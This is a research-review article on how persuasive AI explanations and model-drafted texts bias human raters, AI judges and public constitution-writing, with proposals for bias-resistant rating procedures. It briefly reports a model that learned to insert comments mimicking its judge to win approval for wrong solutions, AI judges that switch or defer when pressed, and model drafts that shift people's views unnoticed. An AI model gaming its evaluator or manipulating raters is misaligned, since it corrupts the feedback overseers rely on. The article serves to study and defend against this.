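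Raters can see arguments for both answers and still learn which one the model gives as its own. In another study, Recchia and colleagues had half of their participants read a chatbot's arguments for each of two possible answers before questioning it freely, while the other half went straight to the conversation. Those who read the arguments first moved less towards the chatbot's own answer and were more accurate on the questions it got wrong. They were right 73% of the time overall, compared with 69% for the others, but this difference was not statistically reliable. Their probability estimates were also less accurate than the other group's.

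### What it costs to hide the model's answer

Evidence alone looked best on 280 sentences that the researchers chose because the assistant was unreliable on them. If raters' gains and losses were the same size as in the first wave, reasoning with a verdict would beat no help when the assistant was right more than 53% of the time, and would beat evidence alone when it was right more than about 74% of the time. Jain and colleagues found that some of the fuller displays did better than evidence on sentences where the assistant was more confident.

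Showing raters the assistant's verdict helped them most on those sentences, but the assistant alone was more accurate there than any group of raters. A developer who wanted only correct labels could therefore have used its verdicts without the raters.

Hiding the answer can also leave people with too little help. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) examined cases where a doctor's first opinion differed from the diagnosis of a simulated AI assistant. Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. But they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. A doctor whose trust is low may need an explanation.

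Srinivasan and Thomason showed people supporting explanations when their trust was low and counter-arguments when it was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. People had to report their trust after every problem because the researchers could not infer it accurately enough from behaviour. Participants also learned the right answer after each problem, which people rating chatbot answers rarely do.

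Hiding the answer does the most obvious harm on questions that are beyond most raters. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, 192 participants answered questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They knew that the chatbot was usually but not always right. They were right 55% of the time on their own, barely better than guessing, and 71% of the time after talking to the chatbot, so keeping it from them would have meant far more wrong labels. There may also be no short quotation that settles such a question, in which case a rater can't have the evidence without the reasoning.

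Yet the chatbot's own answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have done better still by copying them. Copied labels would be of little use to a developer, because on the other 25% of questions they would repeat mistakes that a person's judgement could have corrected.

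## Constitutional feedback: AI judges swayed by explanations, and people approving principles a model has written

A developer who wants to avoid raters' mistakes can have an AI judge make every comparison and leave people to decide which principles it applies, as in Constitutional AI. A model's writing can still affect the labels. The judge may be swayed by the justification that comes with an answer, and the people who approved the principles may have been influenced by a model that drafted them or argued for them.

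### Fourteen judges and the same answers

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues tested 14 AI judges on questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. One of the judges, GPT-5.4 mini, had earlier answered 180 of the questions, 84 of them correctly. The judges could see the image but had no answer key. They rated each answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", both on its own and with a short explanation. Only the explanation changed, so a consistent difference between the ratings must come from it.

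One question is which country on a chart had the second-lowest GDP per person at the end of the period. The answer is "Ethiopia", and the explanation is that Pakistan's line ends lowest and Ethiopia's ends just above it. A judge can check both statements against the chart.

The table shows how often the 14 judges rejected answers, on average. These averages give d′, which measures how well the judges told right answers from wrong ones, and c, which is lower when they accepted answers more readily.

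| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| An ordinary explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.61 | −0.84 |
| Generic text | 45.5% | 25.1% | 0.56 | −0.39 |
| Reasoning about a different question | 74.5% | 54.0% | 0.56 | 0.38 |

Ordinary explanations made the judges more likely to accept answers but did little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Cai and colleagues got nearly the same result when they calculated both measures for each judge separately and averaged the changes, with c falling by 0.39 and d′ rising by 0.04. The 95% confidence interval for the change in d′ runs from −0.16 to 0.26, so explanations may have slightly improved or worsened the judges' ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but the shift towards acceptance is much clearer. Step-by-step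 reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini wrote along with its answer had about the same effect as ordinary explanations, and so did arguments it wrote specifically to persuade.

Google DeepMind's human fact-checkers also became much more accepting, and only slightly more discerning, when they saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but these results give no reason to think that replacing human raters with AI judges removes contamination.

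The judges' overall accuracy fell only from 58.3% to about 56.5%, because accepting more right answers made up for most of the extra mistakes. With the same rejection rates, accuracy would rise from 70% to 76% on a set in which 80% of the answers were right.

Many of these judges were poor at the underlying task, and on average they could answer only 52% of the questions themselves. A judge that can't read a chart has little to go on except the explanation, so Cai and colleagues added 70 easier questions and paired them with deliberately wrong answers. The judges answered 93% of these questions correctly on their own. Being able to answer the question reduced the effect of the explanation but did not remove it. The judges rejected 84% of the wrong answers without an explanation, and 77% when the answer came with a persuasive argument.

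### Which explanations move a judge

The generic text in the table referred to careful examination of the image but included no details from it. It made the judges slightly stricter, so the presence of an explanation alone can't account for the shift towards acceptance, and the explanation had to support the particular answer.

Showing the judges reasoning about a different question made them reject three quarters of the wrong answers, but also more than half of the right ones. Their instructions asked only whether the answer was correct, so a right answer with irrelevant reasoning should have passed. The judges evidently relied partly on whether the explanation fitted the answer, instead of just checking the answer against the image.

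Pointing to evidence could also mislead the judges. In a separate test about objects in pictures, 12 of the judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers when the answers came without an explanation and 57.5% when they came with one. When the researchers also drew a red box around the object that the answer named, the figure fell to 50.3%. For a wrong answer, the box marked a real object in the picture, but not the right one. Selective quotation could mislead a human fact-checker in a similar way.

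Most of these tests kept the explanation separate from the answer. When Cai and colleagues merged them into one reply, as a chatbot usually does, explanations raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.20 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 when the two were separate. Explanations also raised ratings of right answers by more in the merged format.

### Two exceptions and some weak remedies

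Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Gemini's criterion shifted by almost the same amount with ordinary explanations as with generic text, so the content of an explanation seems to have mattered little to its verdicts. Luna's d′, which measures how well it tells right answers from wrong ones, rose by 0.50 with explanations, but it also rose by 0.29 with generic text, which contained no information about the answer. In the test about objects in pictures, explanations also made Luna more accepting.

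When wrong answers came with explanations, the rate at which the other four proprietary judges rejected them fell by 4 to 13 percentage points. The open models' rate fell by about 20 points on average, so more capable judges may be harder to sway. All the proprietary judges ran at their lowest reasoning setting and might do better with more reasoning. But explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers when the researchers asked judges to reason before judging.

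Cai and colleagues tried adding a sentence to the instructions of 10 judges. The most effective sentence told the judge to be conservative about accepting answers, and increased the rejection of wrong answers by 25% compared with the same explanations and no added sentence. The next most effective told the judge to work out its own answer first, and increased rejection by 13%. Warnings that the explanation might be biasing or persuasive had less effect. The results also varied widely between models. The instruction to be conservative raised the rejection rate by 22.7 points for Gemma 3-12B but lowered it by one point for InternVL3.5-8B, so a developer would have to test it on the particular judge.

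None of these judges was applying a constitution. A principle such as "choose the most truthful response" requires a similar check of an answer against the facts, so explanations would probably also sway a judge applying it. Their effect is harder to predict for a principle about friendliness or respect, where no answer key exists.

### Judges told that they had chosen the other answer

Wu adapted the swapped-choice experiment for 15 AI judges. Each judge read a pair of answers from HH-RLHF, chose one and gave a reason. Wu then wrote "Great, so you preferred Response", followed by the letter of the answer the judge had rejected, and asked what made that response stronger.

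Nine of the models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of trials. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 rejected response A as unhelpful and repetitive, then praised it as "focused, clear, and relevant" after being told that it had preferred A.

The nine models seem to have done much better than the human raters, who failed to report 91% of swaps, but the models could read their earlier choice in the conversation, while the raters had to remember theirs. Wu therefore repeated the test with models that had given only a letter, without reasons. Acceptance of swaps rose significantly in four of the 15 models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still objected almost every time.

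Wu concludes that some models compared the false statement with the wording of their earlier reasoning, without going back to the two answers. That fits the results, but the letter a model had chosen was still in the conversation, so even DeepSeek-R1 had enough information to object. It may have treated the message as a request to argue for the other answer, and complied unless it had already written an argument against that answer. Some people in the photograph experiment similarly gave reasons for a picture they knew they had not chosen.

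In another version, the message correctly named the model's choice, then said without argument that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median model switched to the other response in 91.4% of trials. This figure excludes two of the 15 models because a coding error had mixed the two kinds of message in their trials. Many HH-RLHF pairs are close calls, and deferring to a user on a matter of taste can be reasonable. But a model that almost always defers can't provide a second opinion once the user has stated a preference.

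Wu also reports that models accepted the false statement more often when their first preference was weak, but counted a preference as weak if it disagreed with the existing human label. A model can be sure of a choice that a rater didn't share, so this result is limited evidence about the effect of confidence.

Developers normally record an AI judge's first verdict and don't argue with it, so the experiment doesn't show that AI judges' labels are wrong. The result matters more when developers question a judge about its verdicts or let several judges discuss a case. It may also matter when the text under review seems to come from someone with authority over the judge. Kenton and colleagues' model learned to add comments that looked like the judge's own, and it won approval for wrong solutions.

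### Reasons written after the verdict

A developer may read an AI judge's reasons to check that it is applying the constitution properly. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether such reasons depend on the text under review or on irrelevant labels. Five small open models compared pairs of summaries. In most tests, one model had written both summaries as paraphrases, so there was no good reason to prefer either. The researchers labelled one summary as written by a language model and the other as written by older software, swapped those labels, or attached a meaningless but official-looking badge.

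Swapping the labels barely changed the verdicts of judges working in the usual way, but Tapwal and colleagues report that the judges' explanations changed even when the verdict stayed the same. About 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations in these cases used wording that matched the false label, compared with at most 10% for three of the other models. This is weak evidence that the labels shaped the reasons, because the measure doesn't subtract how often explanations written without labels would match by chance.

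The reported amount of rewriting is also doubtful. The average distance between the old and new explanations was about 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the paper's formula, any distance above 0.5 means the numerical representations of the two texts point in opposing directions. That is implausible for two explanations that reach the same verdict about the same summaries.

Tone had a clearer effect. When the researchers rewrote one summary to sound more assertive without changing its facts, between 4% and 11% of verdicts moved towards it. Asking the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding raised this to between 8% and 14%. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that judges given these criteria reward an assertive tone when they assess qualities such as fluency.

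Their remedy, which they call Proof-Before-Preference, makes the judge collect evidence before it ranks anything:

1. The judge writes notes on each criterion, quoting the passages that support them, and gives no verdict.
2. It scores each summary from those notes alone and can't add or change any evidence.
3. The scores determine the ranking, and the judge's explanation must refer to the notes.

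With this method, the assertive tone changed at most 2% of verdicts. When the researchers revealed that the labels had been false, judges using the method changed between 5% and 22% of their verdicts, compared with 76% to 85% for judges working in the usual way. Since the false labels had barely affected the usual judges' verdicts in the first place, many of those judges' changes may reflect the same readiness to give in that Wu observed.

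Part of the improvement comes from ties. Judges using the method declared ties on 82% to 94% of the equal pairs, whereas judges working the usual way almost never did. A tie is the right verdict for equal summaries, but a judge that called every pair a tie would also seem unaffected by tone and labels. Developers would need to know whether the method still picks the better answer when there is one. Tapwal and colleagues studied only summaries and reported no confidence intervals. Because the judge selects its own evidence, it could also form a preference first and then choose quotations to support it.

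### How one bad principle affects many labels

Suppose 200 raters each label 500 pairs, for a total of 100,000 labels. If one rater misunderstands what "helpful" means, the mistake affects at most 500 labels, and other raters' mistakes may skew the labels in other directions. Now suppose an AI judge produces all 100,000 labels, applying one of a constitution's 20 principles at random to each pair. If one principle is badly worded, it would affect about 5,000 labels. If the judge reads the whole constitution every time, that principle can influence all 100,000.

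The errors also favour the same kind of answer. A reasonable-sounding principle such as "Choose the response that explains itself most fully" rewards justifications whether or not the answer is right. Suppose two kinds of answer would otherwise each win half the time, and this principle makes the judge 40 percentage points more likely to choose the kind with more explanation. If the judge applies it to one pair in 20, the overall split becomes 52 to 48, which is a reward gap of 0.08 under the Bradley–Terry formula. Strong training with β at 0.1 would then raise the favoured kind from half of a model's answers to 69%.

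As with any shared bias, collecting more labels would not remove this gap, and test labels made under the same constitution would not reveal it. One advantage of a constitution over a large group of raters is that anyone can read the faulty sentence. A developer who spots it can rewrite it and have the judge label the pairs again.

An error in a principle doesn't necessarily have an equally strong effect on the finished model. *C3AI* (2025) reviews earlier work in which a few general principles produced fairly harmless assistants, and specific ones steered behaviour in more detail. It adds that researchers had not yet investigated how closely a model follows individual principles in its constitution.

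### Principles from 1,002 Americans

A developer can ask the public to write the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, did this with a sample of 1,002 American adults. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot on Polis, an online deliberation website, and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals, choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass". After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and unsuitable proposals, 275 statements remained.

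To avoid choosing principles that suited only a majority, the researchers divided voters into two groups with similar opinions and gave each statement this score:

score = share of group A expected to agree × share of group B expected to agree

A statement supported by 90% of each group scores 0.81, while one supported by everyone in group A and half of group B scores 0.50. The researchers kept statements scoring above about 0.72, a cut-off that gave the new constitution as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's existing one. They then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than the other on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and the two did about equally well in mathematics and language. The researchers did not directly measure how closely either model followed its principles.

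People wrote these principles without a model's help, but they read other statements first. The researchers supplied 21 examples to start the process, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements, or all those available if there were fewer, before they could propose their own. Huang and colleagues think the examples made little difference because they soon became a small part of the list. Still, the first participants read the examples before writing, and later participants read what the first had written. Leaving the examples out caused other problems, since people in a pilot without them were often confused and proposed things outside the scope of the exercise.

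Researchers also changed the wording after the vote, so the public never voted on the final text. They merged similar statements and rewrote each one as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Three people merged the statements independently and settled their differences by consensus. If a developer had a model do this editing, the model could change the principles without anyone voting on the changes.

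Huang and colleagues also showed both finished models some principles that appeared only in the public constitution. The model trained on that constitution tended to agree with them, while the other tended to disagree or decline to take a position. This comes from a small set of prompts, but it suggests that a trained model asked to help people review its constitution may argue for a principle because its training already rewarded that principle.

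### Statements a model writes for a group

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine comes closer to having people approve principles that a model has written. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it on British political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. In groups of about five, people privately wrote their opinions. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system then chose statements through a simulated election. Members ranked these, wrote criticisms of the winner, and ranked a revised set. The developers had trained the system to win people's endorsement.

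People preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time over those of human mediators, who could earn a bonus for writing the preferred one. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer, and people tended to favour longer statements, but the machine's still received stronger endorsement after the researchers adjusted for length.

People's positions also moved. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a group split 80 to 20 would score 60. Agreement rose by an average of about eight points across three sets of groups. In one set, the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

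After each round, participants also said whether their view had changed. They reported no change in 60.3% of rounds and said they had moved closer to the group in 30.1%. But in 66.6% of rounds, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had first written. These figures imply that in at least a quarter of rounds, people preferred the model's text to their own while reporting no change of mind. The model may simply have put their view better, but it may also have changed that view slightly without their noticing, as happened in the choice blindness experiments.

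People can also approve a statement without believing it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that common ground, in the technical sense, consists of claims people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them. Tessler and colleagues likewise suggest that people may endorse a statement because they think the process was fair. A developer who turned such statements into a constitution would train a model on what people could tolerate together, which may be a good basis for shared rules but does not record what each person prefers. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may itself conflict with the purpose of deliberation.

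### Good reasons or drift towards the draft

Someone who approves a principle after reading a model's draft may have learned something from it. For example, she may not have considered that a rule against medical advice would also stop a chatbot from telling someone to call an ambulance. The draft gave her a good reason to change her mind if that point would have persuaded her regardless of its source or wording. But if she would have moved just as far towards a draft with the opposite rule, she was adopting whatever view she was shown.

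Some of the Habermas Machine results suggest that people were not approving just any well-written text. In one experiment, 245 people wrote criticisms and then ranked new statements from two versions of the system, only one of which had seen the criticisms. They preferred the statements that took their criticisms into account.

Tessler and colleagues tested whether reading other people's views was enough to bring a group together by having 372 people rate one another's opinions without any group statement. These opinions usually included reasons, yet agreement did not increase. The drafting itself may have pulled people together, or one clear statement may convey a group's reasons better than five separate paragraphs. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the effect probably doesn't depend on a model having written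 the draft.

The most striking changes occurred in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Separate groups moved in the same direction, possibly because the same arguments persuaded them or because the same model had written all the drafts. The assembly heard no expert testimony, and the system did not check facts.

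Tessler and colleagues checked whether the model's own bias had caused the changes. Groups that saw more statements leaning towards one side did not move significantly further towards it. But in the main experiments, 96% of the statements fell within the range of opinions group members had already expressed, so the results provide little evidence about what would happen if a model's draft promoted the model's own position.

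Experiments with writing assistants have tested that more directly. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes a study by Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. They were twice as likely as people without an assistant to write a paragraph supporting that side, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

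Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. As people wrote, an assistant suggested sentence completions that favoured one side. According to Scientific American, their attitudes moved towards that side, even when they used none of the suggested text.

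This is better evidence of drift because the researchers chose which side the assistant favoured, independently of the participants' opinions. Similar suggestions had less effect when people read them as ordinary text than when they appeared during writing, so their arguments can't explain the whole shift. Scientific American reports that participants tended not to notice the bias or the change in their own thinking. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect. Asking people whether a model's draft influenced them is therefore unlikely to reveal much.

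The experiments on writing assistants measured attitudes soon after the task, and they dealt with public policy rather than rules for a chatbot. A draft may sway people more on how an AI should weigh honesty against tact, which few have thought about, than on the death penalty, on which many have held a view for years. No result here confirms this.

None of these studies compared people's approval of the same principles with and without a model's defence of them, so the size of the effect on a constitution is unknown. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, people voted on statements written by other people and the researchers. The Habermas Machine's users saw a new statement each time, and never saw a version without the supporting arguments. In the studies of writing assistants, people expressed opinions with a model's help but were not asked to approve a rule.

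A small effect could still change which principles enter the constitution. Suppose 80% of one group and 85% of the other would support a principle after reading it alone. Its score under Huang and colleagues' formula would be 0.68, below their cut-off of about 0.72. If a model's defence raised support by five percentage points in each group, the score would be 0.77 and the principle would be included.

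## Designing a rating task that resists the influence of the answers being rated

Developers can't stop models from writing persuasive answers, but they can choose what raters see and when they see it. The experiments described so far suggest an order. For the answer about ending a lease early, it could work like this:

1. Before anyone rates an answer, the developer settles what raters should judge, such as whether the answer is correct for this lease.
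2. The rater reads the question and the bare answer, "yes". She records a verdict and her confidence in it, and she may choose "can't tell".
3. She reads the break clause itself, with a link to the full lease and no commentary.
4. She reads the model's reasoning last, next to a case for "no", or doesn't read it at all.
5. She records a second verdict, which the software stores without overwriting the first.

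The procedure doesn't suit a mathematical proof, where the argument is the answer. Many chatbot replies give the reasons and the answer in the same sentence, so someone has to rewrite the reply to separate them, which costs money and may change the answer.

### Settling the criteria

Raters given the same instruction may still judge different things. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. If the criterion is vague, raters may also adopt a criterion from the justification. For example, a rater who reads there how carefully the model cited the lease may start judging the citations.

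Clear instructions change how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people how many points each event was worth, then had them compare short paths a delivery vehicle took across a grid. A person could prefer a path because it earned more points, or because its moves were closer to the best ones available. An algorithm that learns from these choices has to assume one or the other. The researchers trained two groups of ten people, one to use each criterion. Each group's choices fitted its criterion significantly better than the choices of ten people without this training.

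Changing only the question had a smaller effect. With nine people per group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices significantly towards counting points. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made no significant difference. In another version of the game, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people think about where the vehicle would end up, but choices shifted significantly towards judging the quality of the decisions instead. A developer should therefore test a new wording on a small group before using it on thousands of pairs.

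These results also show a danger in training raters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted people's choices to match the algorithm's assumption, and they could check the outcome because they had set the points themselves. Nobody knows the true value of a chatbot's answer, so a developer who coaches raters until their choices fit a reward model may be teaching them her own opinions, and the better fit would look like better data. A closer fit didn't always help even in the game, where the algorithm learned worse rewards from people trained to count points than from untrained people. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of working out rewards when the algorithm assumes people choose by counting points.

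Training also takes effort. When people learned a criterion in one game and then judged paths in another, they carried over the simpler criterion but not the harder one. The researchers suspect fatigue was the reason.

### Deciding before seeing the model's case

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether people rely less on wrong advice when the software makes them think first. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs, which showed the advice only after they had made their own choice, after a 30-second wait, or when they asked for it.

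The table shows the share of people who picked the right ingredient. The middle column is calculated from the other two, so its figures are approximate.

| Help from the AI | AI wrong | AI right | All meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 40% | 42% |
| Advice and explanation immediately | 8% | 72% | 56% |
| One of the three delayed designs | 27% | 67% | 57% |

The delayed designs recovered nearly half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong advice, but they brought no overall gain, apparently because people also used correct advice a little less. The table pools the three designs because Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between them, so deciding first may work no better than a pause.

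Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether people's accuracy depends on judging before or after they see an AI's assessment. They asked 150 people to judge three criminal cases from witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI system agreed with the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. In the third case, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged after seeing it.

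The people who had judged first then saw the AI's wrong assessment and chose whether to confirm or modify it. Only 43.2% now gave the right answer, which was not significantly better than the 34.2% in the group that had seen the AI's assessment first. Committing to an answer had led to good first verdicts but did little to keep the second ones accurate. Software that kept only the latest verdict would have lost most of the benefit. The form may have exaggerated the change between verdicts, because it asked people to edit the AI's assessment instead of restating their own.

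Unaided judgements aren't necessarily good, and the AI's help was valuable when it was right. Among people who saw that help first, 63.2% judged both of the other cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged alone.

Some annotation projects already collect the human judgement first. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) at the language-learning company Duolingo had people label short texts for what they implied about the speaker, such as that the speaker was an adult or a vegetarian. The raters saw the model's output only after making their first judgements, partly because of what Schroeder and colleagues had found about suggested labels. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset of preferences about how AI agents handle private information, raters submitted their labels, preference and written explanation before seeing an AI-generated comparison of the two responses. Collecting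 the explanation first also stops raters from copying the AI's reasons.

Gao and colleagues did not test whether the delay improved their labels. They did find that when people working unaided in an earlier round applied a label, they were usually right, but for many labels they missed about half of the texts that deserved it. The model identified some of the missed texts, including an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" The share missed in ordinary work was probably smaller, because the researchers had selected texts on which people and the model disagreed.

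### People who keep their first answer

Committing to an answer could make raters too stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists who checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw an AI system's predictions from the start, and the other eight made provisional diagnoses before seeing them.

Those eight radiologists changed their minds on only 5% of the findings where they had disagreed with the AI. They probably should have done so more often, since the AI was right on 94% of all findings and they were right on 90%. On the findings with the most reliable answer key, they were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, versus 62% for radiologists who saw its predictions immediately. When the AI was right, they were right 94% of the time, versus 96% for the other group. With so few radiologists, both differences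 are uncertain, but they suggest the same trade-off Buçinca and colleagues found.

The radiologists barely changed their answers, while many of the people judging criminal cases abandoned a correct verdict. Expertise or confidence could explain the difference. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. People switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they had been least confident and 35.9% when they had been most confident. The cases came from only 27 people, and the researchers ran this analysis after the main study.

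Recording how confident raters are in their first verdict helps a developer interpret any later change. A switch matters little if the rater was guessing, but if she was sure, the developer should find out whether a fact or the answer's tone changed her mind.

The option to answer "can't tell" belongs in the first judgement for a similar reason. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that advice had this effect even when it was wrong and people earned money for accuracy. Payment made people more willing to withhold an answer, but not as willing as they were without the advice. If a developer offers the option only after the rater has read the model's case, much of the rater's doubt will already be gone.

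### Evidence before argument

In Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, sourced evidence alone helped raters without making them less accurate when the assistant was wrong. A rater who also has to read the assistant's argument should probably read the evidence first. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of reading order with 278 people who rated four Amazon products. Each person read an AI summary of customer reviews and a set of four actual reviews, one after the other, and gave a new rating after each.

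A summary shown before the reviews moved people's attitudes by an average of about 0.9 points on a five-point scale, compared with about 0.4 when it was shown afterwards. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. People could therefore correct a first impression from the summary once they read the reviews, and the summary swayed them less if they had read the reviews first.

The products had no correct rating, so the smaller shift doesn't prove that people judged better. The researchers had also edited the summaries to be clearly positive or negative, and real summaries are usually more balanced. The experiment is still useful for choosing a reading order, because the products and materials were the same and people's ratings shifted by different amounts depending on what they read first.

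Finding evidence takes time, and a model's selected quotations can leave out an exception on the next page. It helps to link to the full document and to have someone who hasn't seen the model's answer search for evidence. Presenting an opposing case also has a drawback, because it reduces the model's help to raters when the model is right. For many items, the easiest choice is to leave out the justification.

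### Which judgement to train on

If both verdicts agree, the developer can use either. When they differ, the right choice depends on what a good reason could change.

For a factual question, the better verdict is the one more likely to be true, and a developer can estimate this from items with known answers. Suppose half of those items contain a right answer from the model and half a wrong one. After reading the reasoning, raters switch from rejecting to accepting on 12% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Switching was therefore correct in 12 cases out of 22, or 55%. If 80% of the answers in ordinary work are right, the same raters' switches will be correct 83% of the time:

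(0.8 × 12) ÷ (0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 10) = 0.83

The second verdict is then usually the better label. But its errors all favour convincing wrong answers, and a reward model can learn that bias. If the budget allows, the developer should send the changed items to someone who can check the facts and hasn't read the model's reasoning.

The opposite default suits matters of taste. Suppose a rater prefers one goldfish poem, then switches to the other after reading its model's explanation of why it is clever. Her first verdict is the better record of how the poems struck her. The explanation may have pointed out a good line she had missed, but most readers of the poem won't have the explanation. When users will see an explanation with the answer, the developer can ask separately whether it was useful.

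Neither default suits questions of value, such as how bluntly a chatbot should tell someone that their business plan is weak. A rater who preferred the gentle reply might change her mind on reading that the user is about to borrow money, in which case her first verdict didn't reflect something she cares about. Or she might have been swayed by the more confident prose. The developer can show her the item again later, with a case for the gentle reply. If she still prefers the blunt one, her second verdict is a reasonable label. If she switches again, she may have no settled view to train on.

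Developers can also use both verdicts with different weights. In a comparison where the rater first chose A and then B, let w be the weight on B. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the score gap that best fits the two labels is

r(B) − r(A) = ln(w ÷ (1 − w))

With equal weights, the gap is zero, so the reward model treats the pair as a tie. A weight of 0.7 on the second verdict gives B a lead of 0.85. At Duolingo, a senior expert reviewed some of the disputed labels and kept the rater's original label unless clear evidence contradicted it. Discarding every pair with a changed verdict would be simpler, but many of these pairs are probably close calls, and in Wu's experiment, mistakes on close pairs damaged a reward model the most.

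### A randomised audit

If the rater's two verdicts differ, she may have learned something from the clause, followed the model's reasoning, or given a different answer by chance. The change alone doesn't show which, and asking her is unlikely to settle it. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the AI summary moved people's ratings more than the reviews did in about 27% of cases, but people ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6%.

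A developer can use ordinary rating work to test how the justification affects raters' verdicts. For a random share of items, the software hides the justification and keeps everything else the same, including the request for a second verdict. The developer also mixes in answers known to be right or wrong. These should come from the current model, because a new model may be more convincing than earlier ones and because raters might recognise mistakes that a person wrote for the test.

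Raters should see some items again after days or weeks, and others again in different words. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend both, along with a random order to catch raters who settle for the first acceptable option. The repeats also show how often raters change their verdicts when nobody shows them an argument. If that rate is 12%, a 15% rate after they read an argument is mostly ordinary instability.

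Rating the known answers produces no new training labels, so the developer pays for those ratings only to check the others. Hiding justifications costs less because the ratings of ordinary items remain usable.

### How many ratings the audit needs

Suppose raters accept 40% of wrong answers when the justification is hidden, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 50% when they can read it. She accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 on the bell curve, and the number of ratings of wrong answers she needs in each group is

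n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.50) ÷ (0.50 − 0.40)² ≈ 385

Detecting a rise of five points would take about 1,530 ratings per group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. The developer needs a similar number of ratings of correct answers to find out whether raters learned anything.

The formula treats every rating as independent, but a lenient rater is lenient on many items. If each rater stays in one group and judges m items, and ratings from the same person have a correlation of ρ, the developer should multiply n by

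1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 wrong answers per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, so the audit needs about 1,117 ratings from 56 raters in each group. If the developer instead hides the justifications on only some of each rater's items, each rater can be compared with herself, which usually requires fewer ratings. But raters who have read many of the model's arguments may start to imagine them on items where they are hidden.

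The wrong answers also need to vary. If 385 people judge the same mistake about a break clause, the developer learns little about other mistakes.

### Telling learning from acceptance

The invented results below show one outcome for raters who didn't see justifications and three possible outcomes for raters who did. d′ measures how well raters tell right answers from wrong ones, and a lower c means they accept answers more readily.

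| Justification | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Shown, and raters learn | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Shown, and raters only accept more | 78% | 50% | 0.77 | −0.39 |
| Shown, and raters do both | 88% | 50% | 1.17 | −0.59 |

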